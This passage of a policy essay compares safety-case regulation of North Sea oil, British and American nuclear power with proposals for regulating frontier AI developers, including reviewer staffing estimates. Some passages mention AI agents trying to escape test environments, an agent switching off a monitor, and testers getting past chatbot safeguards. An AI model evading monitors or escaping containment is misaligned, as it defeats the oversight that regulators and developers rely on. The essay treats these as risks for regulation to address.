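The theory is much worse at explaining when each country changed its system. British installations already varied in 1980, when the government's committee left the old system in place. Installations in the Gulf of Mexico varied even more, from small shallow-water platforms to huge deepwater ones, yet the United States kept its detailed rules the longest. Each country made the change after a disaster, and Bennear also finds that accidents largely drove the timing.

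The reformers' reasons do resemble those in the theory. Cullen doubted that inspectors could judge a company's management by sampling its equipment, and the American commission thought that written rules could not keep up with technology. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015) similarly argues that independent firms in Norway, which develop complex systems together, can create hazards that none of them anticipates. Governments probably understood these problems before each disaster but lacked the political support to act. The offshore record therefore supports using the theory to choose a style of regulation, but it doesn't show that governments choose this way or that process regulation works.

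### Which North Sea conditions exist for AI

The British and Norwegian regimes depended on much more than a requirement to write a document. Frontier AI has some of the same advantages but lacks several that took the oil industry decades to build.

| Condition in the North Sea | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Few enough companies for detailed review (HSE inspected 47 in 2015) | Present: there are far fewer frontier developers |
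| Companies that can pay for their own regulation | Present, though a law would have to set the fees |
| A regulator with specialists and the power to refuse | Mostly missing: outside experts test models, but the developer usually decides |
| Detailed standards that a safety case can cite | Present for basic information security, largely missing for containing agents or preventing misuse |
| Years of consistent data on near misses | Missing: developers report some incidents, in different ways |
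| Organised workers with a formal role | Mostly missing |

Money and a small number of companies are the hardest of these conditions for a government to create, and AI already has both. Within a few years, a legislature could give a regulator the power to refuse and the budget to hire specialists, though the regulator would have to compete with the salaries that developers pay. Standards and accident data will take longer. Until they exist, an AI developer would have to argue from scratch many points that an oil company can settle by citing a standard, and the people reviewing its safety case would need more skill than HSE's reviewers.

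The role of workers may be the hardest part of offshore regulation to reproduce in AI. Officials, companies and unions all told the Transportation Research Board that trust among the three groups made the North Sea regimes possible. Offshore workers know the equipment and are the most likely to die if a safety case is wrong. Employees of an AI developer also know its systems, but few belong to a union, many own shares that gain value from a successful release, and most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders. A law could give employees the right to read the safety case and speak privately to the regulator, but it would also need someone to represent the public.

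## What nuclear regulation shows

Nuclear regulators, like offshore regulators, try to prevent disasters that happen too rarely for counts of them to be a useful measure of safety. Britain relies on safety cases, while the United States began with detailed requirements for how companies design and run reactors. Over the past 40 years, each country has moved toward the other's approach. American regulators have added goals and risk calculations to their requirements, and British guidance has become almost a rulebook.

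### British licences and American requirements

A company needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to build or run a reactor in Britain. The operator must comply with 36 licence conditions (Fingleton, 2025, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*). Most require it to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for some aspect of safety, and let it decide what those arrangements are. Before each main stage of a plant's life, such as construction or operation, the operator writes a safety case to show that it understands the hazards and has made the risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). ONR's inspectors judge the case against published Safety Assessment Principles.

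The principles include nine numerical targets, each with two levels. If a plant exceeds the higher one, the basic safety level, ONR considers restricting it or shutting it down. If a plant is below the lower one, the basic safety objective, ONR doesn't think further scrutiny is worth its inspectors' time, though the operator must still reduce the risk if it reasonably can. Britain therefore adds performance standards to process regulation, but only two of the levels are legal limits, and the rest guide inspectors' judgement.

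American rules for licensing reactors date from 1956. The agency that wrote them also promoted nuclear power, until Congress moved regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975. That year a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The NRC responded with a rule that gives operators a few ways to stop one fire from disabling both a safety system and its backup. For example, they can separate the two sets of cables with a wall that resists fire for three hours, or leave 20 feet of clear space between them and install detectors and automatic fire suppression.

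An American inspector can check the 20-foot distance with a tape measure. A British operator can choose a different distance but has to justify it in its safety case, and ONR needs an inspector who understands fires well enough to judge the argument.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back its emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

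President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. That October, it reported that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes, and it blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the NRC itself. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

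The Kemeny Commission thought regulators and companies had come to treat compliance with a mass of rules as if it were safety. It also thought they had concentrated on sudden breaks in large pipes and paid too little attention to small leaks. Lord Cullen made much the same complaint about offshore inspection a decade later.

The NRC first reacted by adding more requirements, then gradually introduced other kinds of rule. One of the most important was the maintenance rule of 1991, which took effect in 1996. It requires operators to set performance goals for equipment that matters to safety, such as a maximum number of failures for a pump. Operators must monitor the equipment and take corrective action when it misses a goal. This is a process duty that depends on measurable results, and it works only if inspectors check that operators haven't set easy goals.

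In 2000 the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process. Operators report indicators every quarter, and the NRC grades each one green, white, yellow or red. The indicator for unplanned shutdowns, for example, turns from green to white if a reactor has more than three in 7,000 hours of operation. The NRC also grades what its inspectors find, partly by how much a fault raises the calculated chance of core damage. It inspects plants with worse grades more.

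In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that boric acid had eaten a hole the size of an American football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Less than half an inch of lining was holding in the pressure. The plant's indicators had all been green because none of them measured corrosion. An AI regulator that graded developers' incident reports in the same way would also miss any hazard it had not thought to count.

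### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Engineers estimate the likelihood of a meltdown using probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of many smaller failures. The first major American study, published in 1975, found that small leaks and operator errors contributed substantially to the risk. Reviewers criticised the study for understating its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. The study looked much more useful after the accident at Three Mile Island two months later.

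The calculation starts with an initiating event. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. It has two diesel generators, and if both fail, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core.

Engineers use a fault tree to work backwards from a failure to its causes. A diesel generator may fail to start (a 1% chance), lose its own cooling (0.6%) or run out of fuel (0.4%). Any one of these would disable it, so the engineers add the probabilities and get about 2%. The plant loses its electricity only if both diesels fail, so they multiply: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. If the steam pump has a 5% chance of failing, the expected frequency of core damage is 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.05, or one in a million a year.

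That figure assumes the failures are independent. Dirty fuel could stop both diesels, and so could a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each.

| Assumption | Calculation | Core damage per million years |
|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.05 | 1 |
| One in 20 diesel failures has a cause that also stops the other diesel | 0.05 × 0.00136 × 0.05 | 3.4 |
| In addition, a flood once in 10,000 years cuts the outside power and disables all three machines | The line above + 1/10,000 | About 103 |

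In the second line, both diesels fail from a shared cause with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, and separately with probability 0.019 × 0.019 = 0.00036. If failures were independent, adding a third identical diesel would make the accident 50 times less likely. If the shared cause stops all three, the third diesel only reduces the frequency from 3.4 to about 2.5 per million years. It also doesn't protect against the flood. In 2011 a tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency diesels at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant at once, and three cores melted.

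The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose a chatbot has three safeguards, each of which stops 99% of dangerous requests. Multiplying their failure rates suggests that only one dangerous request in a million gets past all three. But if the safeguards rely on similar models, a disguised request that gets past one may get past the others, and the true figure could be close to one in a hundred.

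Even for reactors, experience provides only a rough check on such calculations. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. By the 3/*n* rule, the average meltdown rate is probably below 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year, but that limit is too loose to confirm that reactors meet the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000. Britain has had fewer reactors, so its record is even weaker evidence. Accident records therefore can't settle whether safety cases or detailed requirements make reactors safer.

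### What engineers know about reactors

Reactor engineers at least have evidence for the parts of the calculation. They know that fuel still gives off about 6 or 7% of its full-power heat just after a shutdown, and how quickly this falls, so they can work out how long the operators have to restore cooling. Plants test their diesel generators regularly and pool the results, which gives the industry failure rates from many thousands of starts. A reactor also has a known set of pipes, valves and cables, and the operator has to review any significant change to them.

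An AI developer has no equivalent of the heat curve to predict when a model will evade its controls. Failure rates from one model may not apply to the next, and nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. People who misuse models also look for weaknesses, whereas a storm is no more likely to hit a plant because its backup diesel generator has dirty fuel. A developer could still draw a fault tree and might find that two of its safeguards share a weakness, but it would have to guess most of the failure probabilities.

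British nuclear regulators faced a milder form of this problem when they studied how operators might use AI inside nuclear plants. The ONR and Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes a 2023 trial with two mock cases, one about using plant data to judge the condition of structures and the other about controlling a robot in a sealed glovebox. The participants found it hard to show that AI systems are reliable. They suggested using other evidence of performance, such as whether the system meets its functional requirements, and introducing AI in phases. They also advised that operators moving a system to a new task should assume its existing training data are no longer adequate.

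ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) later examined two systems that analyse images. It notes that there may be no recognised consensus on how to assure AI, and that operators may need extra protective measures until they understand the risks. Both systems had narrow, defined tasks. Users give a frontier model new tasks every day, so evidence about its reliability will be harder to gather and will go out of date sooner.

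### Identical reactors, varied reactors and new ones

Coglianese and Lazer's theory implies that prescriptive rules suit identical reactors better than varied ones, and the American fire rule supports this. US power companies bought reactors from four manufacturers and hired different engineering firms to design the rest of each plant. Many existing plants had cables less than 20 feet apart and no room for a wall. The NRC granted hundreds of exemptions, and since 2004 it has let operators use risk calculations to justify other arrangements.

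France fits the theory less well. A single company, EDF, built 34 reactors of about 900 megawatts, then 20 of about 1,300 and four of about 1,450. French regulators long relied more on technical discussions with EDF than on binding requirements, even though detailed rules would have been easy to write for such a uniform fleet. With only one operator, they could study its plans closely.

Reactors built to a standard design can also share faults. In late 2021 EDF found cracks in safety pipes at its Civaux plant, and then at other reactors. It shut down reactors across the country to inspect and repair them. Partly because of these shutdowns, French nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022. Similarly, if several AI developers copied the same safeguard, someone who found a way around it could attack all of their models. The theory leaves out this risk and includes similarity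 between firms only as an advantage.

Another problem is that rules written for one type of reactor may not fit new designs. One American rule limits how hot the metal tubes around the fuel may get if a reactor loses its coolant, but a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt has no such tubes. The NRC (2026) acknowledges that it built its existing rules around reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types had to apply for exemptions. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable", according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

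In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that could apply to any type of reactor (Orrick, *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Those rules, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, 2026). Part 53 is optional, and the older rules remain in force.

Under the older rules, probabilistic risk assessment mostly supplements the detailed requirements. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that it is central under Part 53, where it helps determine which equipment counts as important to safety and how the plant prepares for emergencies. Applicants propose their own measures of risk and the goals they will meet. Lawyers and the NRC call this performance-based, but the NRC will judge a calculated risk, because nobody can observe the meltdown rate of a reactor that hasn't been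 built.

The NRC took about seven years to complete Part 53, even though it finished almost two years before its legal deadline. An AI rule that took as long and came out in 2026 would have been started around 2019, when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2.

### How British goals became expectations

In 2025 Britain's prime minister asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on speeding up nuclear projects without making them less safe. Fingleton reported in November that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build them. The taskforce put much of the blame on a system meant to let operators choose their own methods.

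The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) bases its target for public exposure to radiation on an acceptable level of risk. British safety policy treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death to a member of the public as broadly acceptable. Regulators assume that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, even for tiny doses, with each sievert (the unit of dose) adding a 5% risk. Dividing one in a million by 5% gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year, which is ONR's basic safety objective for people living near a plant.

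The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all from natural sources and medicine, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Officially, 0.02 millisieverts is only the level at which inspectors stop asking for more, but the taskforce found that operators and inspectors treat such figures as targets to reach. When the regulator revised its principles in 2006, it lowered the dose targets because typical doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had changed little.

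Guidance on methods tightened in a similar way. Inspectors compare a safety case with "relevant good practice", and the newest plant often sets the standard for the next. When Hitachi-GE submitted a reactor design that already had a record abroad, some inspectors objected to how high it would lift spent fuel. They cited a 30-centimetre limit at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor. One alternative would have required a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but by then the company had spent considerable time and money on the argument.

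Operators share the blame, because they rarely challenge inspectors and sometimes don't ask what ONR would accept. One told the taskforce it had rejected a cheaper manufacturing method because the regulator wouldn't have liked it, but the regulator said nobody had asked. The Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue for cheaper earthquake protection at a new facility, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

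Safety cases grew longer as a result, and operators and regulators hired consultants to write and review them. The taskforce wants operators to write shorter cases that their own staff can use. AI developers could quickly fall into the same habit if a regulator published one accepted safety case and every company copied it.

The taskforce doesn't cite the sources for its case studies, because it wanted people to speak openly, so outsiders can't check them. It also doesn't estimate how much of the cost is due to regulation. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) points out that 22 years passed between the start-up of Sizewell B and the start of work at Hinkley Point C, by which time much of the skilled workforce had retired or left. American projects have also gone badly under a more prescriptive system. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened about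 seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because construction began before the design was complete.

The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, but softened at least one. The taskforce wanted to replace ALARP's test of gross disproportion with ordinary proportionality, whereas the government plans to keep the test and define it in law. The government did not change the legal dose limits or the assumption that even tiny doses carry some risk.

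ONR has broadly welcomed the reforms. Its chief executive, Mike Finnerty, promised to be more agile and "unwavering on safety", according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). ONR has published new guidance on safety cases and a policy stating that the law doesn't prescribe relevant good practice. It planned to finish revising its assessment principles in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

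Supporters of reform think the government is moving too slowly. In *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, Wangmo (2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant headway on only ten recommendations. Some work on defining acceptable risk was more than 90 days late. The Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste in England, warned that carrying out the reforms depends on finding enough nuclear experts.

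### The fight over the American regulator

In May 2025 President Trump ordered what a White House official called a "total and complete reform" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and told it to decide on reactor licences within 18 months. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* quotes Joe Dominguez, head of the country's largest nuclear operator, complaining that companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones". The orders also allow the Energy and Defense departments to approve some reactors on federal land without the NRC.

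The NRC had nine months to propose new rules and 18 to finish them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. It published its main proposal on 1 July 2026, about four months late. POWER describes a 553-page package of 17 changes that would give operators more risk-based alternatives to the old requirements, among other things. Nieh hoped to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

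The NRC did only part of what the president wanted on radiation. His order told it to reconsider the assumption that every dose carries some risk, and to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC concluded that the science doesn't support a threshold below which radiation is safe, as Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains. But it proposed to drop "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP, because it thought the phrase had led to subjective and overly cautious decisions. Britain is trying to fix the same problem by changing how inspectors use ALARP.

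Critics worry most about the NRC's independence. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies reuse safety data from Energy and Defense department reactors. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, argued that some of the data might be classified and that the two federal departments accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and had not lowered any standard, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

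The NRC has also set strict deadlines for hearings at which outsiders contest a licence, though National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that it dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who aren't lawyers. In November it narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts to "novel or noteworthy" issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman supported the change, which is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

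The NRC can provide the independent review it promises only if it has staff who can do it. A junior inspector can check that cables are 20 feet apart, but noticing that a company's risk calculation has left out a flood takes experience. The United States is asking the NRC to make more judgements of the second kind while reducing the staff who can make them. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

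## Deciding whether to require safety cases from frontier developers

An argument for requiring safety cases by law can start from Coglianese and Lazer's two factors, the cost of measuring the harm and the similarity of the firms, but it needs several other premises.

1. Regulators can't cheaply measure the catastrophes that frontier AI might cause, or find a reliable proxy for them.
2. The technology changes fast, and developers use it in different ways.
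3. Performance standards and prescriptive rules will therefore work badly as the main protection against those catastrophes.
4. So the law should require some form of process regulation.
5. Developers know more than officials about how their models could cause harm.
6. Writing a safety case exposes what they know.
7. Reviewers can tell whether the case is convincing.
8. Developers believe the regulator will stop them if it isn't.
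9. Lighter forms of process regulation would protect the public much less.
10. So the law should require safety cases.

The two factors support the argument only as far as step 4, and that step is provisional because process regulation may also work badly. Operators of American chemical plants and offshore platforms must plan for disasters, but they don't have to convince a regulator that their facilities are safe enough before starting work. A safety-case regime adds that requirement, which premises 5 to 9 must justify.

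### What developers know and what they reveal

Buhl and colleagues think developers know more than officials, because most AI experts work for the companies, which also learn about each new model first. Some of their engineers' knowledge is also hard to convey in a report. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, receive no information about how companies train the models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

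Yet AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its testers recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Governments may also know more about potential attackers, since their intelligence agencies follow groups that a developer has never heard of. So developers know more than governments about training and internal use, but not necessarily about misuse. A regulator could help by telling developers, in confidence, which threats a safety case has to cover.

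The best reason to think a safety case exposes what a developer knows is that it shows the reviewer where to look. Suppose a developer claims that its monitors catch 99% of agents' attempts to leave a test environment. The reviewer can ask for the logs of those attempts and count how many were caught. Given only 10,000 pages of logs, she might never find the relevant ones. When a safeguard fails, she can also trace which claims relied on it.

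But the developer chooses which argument a safety case makes. If its staff have seen an agent switch off a monitor, they can build the case on a different safeguard and not mention the monitor. Coglianese and Lazer's warning that firms hide costly discoveries applies strongly to a document that a firm writes to get permission. A safety case is better at exposing weak reasoning than concealed facts. The regulator needs the power to demand internal records and penalise omissions to find concealed facts, and a legislature could grant both powers without requiring safety cases.

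### Whether anyone can judge the case or refuse it

A government can build a capable reviewer, as Britain and Norway did in the North Sea. The Transportation Research Board reports that their offshore regulators replaced checklist inspectors with engineers and other specialists, and that elected officials gave the regulators the money and freedom to do it. AISI already has some of the equivalent skills. It released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, though AISI may have started testing before the announcement.

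The US pipeline regulator shows what happens without enough specialists. When its own staff audit big gas transmission companies, they follow a 132-page manual and check, for example, whether an operator has considered how different threats interact. For local gas networks, the regulator relies on state inspectors whose skills vary. It gives them an 11-page form with about 50 mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the written plan contains a method for ranking risks. An AI regulator short of experts would probably end up with a similar yes-or-no form.

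Experts may disagree about what a good safety case looks like. Buhl and colleagues note that specialists already dispute how much assurance current methods give, and they expect the disagreement to grow as models improve. Checking the evidence may also cost a lot. AISI warned in July that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber capabilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

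Supporters can reply that a case nobody can judge should fail, because the developer has the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues take roughly this position on sufficiently advanced systems. This is right in principle, but an official who can't explain what is wrong with a case will find it hard to block a product worth billions. For now, reviewers can probably judge arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but it is much less clear that they can judge arguments that a capable model will stay under control.

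The US government has shown that it will take frontier models off the market. Its export controls on Anthropic kept two models offline from 12 June to 1 July 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A developer that has lost 19 days of sales will take a threat of refusal seriously.

However, technical review seems to have had little to do with that decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competing for influence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, appears to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but its results had little effect. If refusals work like this, a developer has more reason to hire lobbyists than to improve its safety case.

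The legal test for refusing a model matters as much as the willingness to refuse one. Anthropic has pitched a draft bill to Congress under which the government could block a model only if it foreseeably and imminently threatened to kill or badly injure over 50 people, or to do over $1 billion of damage. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model. The government would have to show that the model is dangerous, whereas a safety-case regime requires the developer to show that it is safe enough. A poorly understood model would therefore go ahead under the draft bill.

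Suppose a model had a 1% chance per year of causing an event that killed 1,000 people. That risk would be 100,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' example safety case, but a judge might well decide that it wasn't imminent.

A regulator can make its threat of refusal more credible by having milder measures available. It could accept a safety case for release to 1,000 users instead of the whole public, or on condition that the developer fixes its monitoring first. Developers know that officials will use powers like these more readily than a ban.

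### Safety cases compared with specific rules

Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with specific rules, such as a required test or training technique. They think safety cases are more flexible, but less transparent and more costly for the developer. On the other points in the table, they think either approach could do better.

| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Can go out of date and fix poor practices in place | Developers can change methods as models change |
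| Transparency | Usually public, clear and fairly short | Often long, technical and partly secret |
| Cost to the developer | Usually lower and more predictable, unless the rules are badly written | Usually higher, with less legal certainty |
| Cost to the regulator | Mostly in writing and updating rules | Mostly in reviewing each case |
| Gaming | Firms can exploit loopholes | A weak case may pass a subjective review |
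| Capture | Firms can lobby over the rules | Reviewers can do favours, or come to depend on firms for their knowledge |

They conclude that safety cases suit the frontier AI industry because it changes quickly, the companies have most of the expertise, and there are only a few of them, all rich enough to pay. In 2024 they were less sure that the risk was high enough to justify the cost, and called that condition only "possible".

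Buhl and colleagues leave the regulator's capacity out of their list of conditions, reasoning that rules take more capacity to write and safety cases take more to review. But a government can borrow experts for a year to write a rule, whereas it needs reviewers every time a developer submits a safety case. They also say that a capable reviewer is essential, so the regulator's capacity to review cases belongs on the list.

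Regulatory capture is also easier to detect with rules. If companies successfully lobby for a weak rule, anyone can read it, but the public can't see when a regulator favours a company in a confidential review. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish their review guidance, explain individual decisions or submit to audits.

A legislature can combine prescriptive rules with safety cases. Regulators could write rules for well-understood risks, and use safety cases to discover good practices that they later require of developers whose models have similar capability. For example, if reviewers had accepted the same containment method in five safety cases, the sixth developer could install it and make a safety case only for what was new.

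### Training, internal use or release

A law also has to specify when a developer must submit its case. Release is the easiest event to identify, but a case written for release comes too late to prevent harm during testing or internal use, such as the attack on Hugging Face. By then, the developer has also paid to develop the model and wants to sell it.

If the law required a safety case before training, a refusal would cost the developer much less. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the case would have to rely on forecasts and on how well the developer contains models during training. Developers also start many training runs, so the law would have to specify which ones require a case.

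Before internal use, the model exists but outsiders can't access it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) already covers some internally deployed models, though only for the risk that they get around human oversight. The company published it in May to explain how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is sceptical of new AI laws. He finds it more practical to require tests of internal models before they help develop their successors than to ban self-improving AI, but he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model is safe enough. The law would also need to define internal use, since one researcher trying a model for an hour shouldn't need a safety case. The requirement could start to apply when a model can change the company's code or run overnight without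 supervision.

The best arrangement is probably a single safety case written in stages. The developer would submit a containment plan before a large training run, the full case before wide internal use, and an update before release. The full case would focus on what the model might do inside the company, and the update on what outsiders might do with it.

### Choosing the reviewer

Anthropic's draft bill would have outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each developer. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. This would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but evaluators could still fear losing the next contract over an unfavourable one. A separate draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would require developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations,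 according to Transformer.

An executive order of June 2026 has government agencies assess models, but only for cyber capabilities and only when developers volunteer. The agencies can have access to a model for up to 30 days before selected partners get it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models it covers. It proposes that independent, federally funded research centres check the work, because they don't depend on developers' money.

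Britain's nuclear regulator also writes the criteria it applies, but it publishes them. The American benchmark is classified, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* reported that in September the White House still hadn't released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August. A regulator may have to keep test questions secret, but if it also hides the standard of proof, outsiders can't tell a strict decision from an arbitrary one.

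### Approval, filing or later inspection

*Management-Based Regulation* describes three ways for a regulator to handle a firm's plan. The regulator can approve the plan before the firm acts, keep it on file without approving it, or review it later, during an inspection or after an accident. Coglianese and Lazer give four factors that affect how early the regulator should get involved.

| Factor | Situation in frontier AI | What it favours |
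|---|---|---|
| Are the criteria for a good plan clear? | No, especially for controlling capable models | Early involvement |
| Do firms have reason to obscure their data or plan only on paper? | Yes, where good controls are expensive | Early involvement |
| Can the regulator help firms plan by sharing its expertise? | Partly: it can pass on threats and lessons from other developers | Early involvement, mildly |
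| Does the regulator have enough resources? | There are few developers, but also few qualified reviewers | Depends on the workload |

The factors favour early involvement, but that doesn't have to mean a veto. When the criteria are unclear, regulators have good reason to talk to developers early, but they would have a poor basis for refusing permission. AISI has no power over developers, but it already works with them by reporting the weaknesses it finds so that they can fix them.

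Buhl and colleagues suggest an interim step in which developers submit safety cases and the regulator learns to review them before it gets any power to restrict a model. Developers might also be more candid, since admitting a weakness wouldn't stop a release. But the regulator could read a convincing account of a serious danger and be unable to do anything about it.

Coglianese and Lazer's factors don't include whether the harm can be undone. Inspection comes too late once a developer has published a model's weights or someone has made a pathogen with a model's help. So a legislature could reasonably start by requiring developers only to file safety cases for most models, but require approval before they publish the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities or release, in any form, a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Inspectors could still check later whether developers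 keep their promises, and a court could use the filed safety case to decide whether a developer had been negligent.

### How many reviewers a regulator would need

The number of reviewers a regulator needs depends mostly on four quantities:

expert-weeks per year = developers × covered models per developer × submissions per model per year × expert-weeks per submission

A submission is either a new safety case or an update to an old one. Offshore regulation gives a rough idea of how much staff time it takes to review one. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had about 125 offshore staff and reviewed about 100 cases a year. If each person works 44 weeks a year, that is at most 55 staff-weeks per case, and the real figure must be much lower because the same staff also inspect platforms. An AI case might take longer to review because developers can cite fewer established standards.

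All the inputs below are assumptions, and readers can replace them with their own.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Covered models per developer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Submissions per model per year | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert-weeks per submission | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Expert-weeks per year | 200 | 1,800 | 14,400 |
| Full-time reviewers | 5 | 41 | 327 |

The range is wide because errors in the inputs multiply, but a legislature controls some of those inputs. If it required an update only after a significant change, cutting submissions in the middle estimate from three to two, the regulator would need 27 reviewers instead of 41. The regulator would also need people to inspect developers, write guidance and handle appeals, which could easily double the total.

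The AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly 100 employees according to The New York Times, and more than 100 technical staff by its own count. It could probably handle the middle workload, but only by giving up much of its research. CAISI could not, because it has less than a third of AISI's staff and about $15 million this year, Transformer reports. CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but testing a model is only part of reviewing a safety case. Neither body has regulatory power.

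The European Commission's AI Office has sole power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*. The middle workload would therefore occupy that whole unit.

The EU AI Office's safety and compliance units together have 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A staff of 160 would comfortably cover the middle estimate, but not the high one.

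Annual averages also understate the staff needed in the busiest weeks. To finish a review that takes 30 person-weeks within 30 days, the regulator needs about seven people working on it full-time. If all five developers submitted cases in the same month, perhaps because they were rushing to match a competitor's release, it would need 35. Those 35 would need the right mix of expertise, since a cybersecurity expert can't do a biologist's part of the review.

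Individual salaries are a bigger obstacle than the total cost. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. If a regulator paid all 41 reviewers £1 million each, a levy on five developers would cost each company about £8 million, which is tiny compared with what they spend on computing. A government would find it harder to justify paying a safety reviewer several times the prime minister's salary.

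### Lighter alternatives

A legislature could require a risk-management system without a safety case, which is roughly what OpenAI's governance framework describes. Inspectors would audit that system instead of reviewing a safety case for every model. If an annual audit took 100 expert-weeks, auditing five developers would require only 11 or 12 auditors. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to demand information and, where necessary, access to models.

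But a company can have a sound system and still release an unsafe model, and this kind of law doesn't require anyone to argue that a particular model is safe enough. The effect of such laws may also fade. In Bennear's study of toxic chemicals, plants under planning laws no longer showed statistically significant improvements after six years, according to the Transportation Research Board. The plants may have run out of easy reductions or stopped taking the planning seriously, which could happen with safety cases too.

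Published risk reports require even fewer resources from the regulator. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to publish safety plans and reports on new models, and to report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Rival companies, academics and journalists could then look for mistakes, which they can't do with a confidential safety case. But a public report has to leave out anything that would help an attacker, and for biological weapons that may be the most important evidence.

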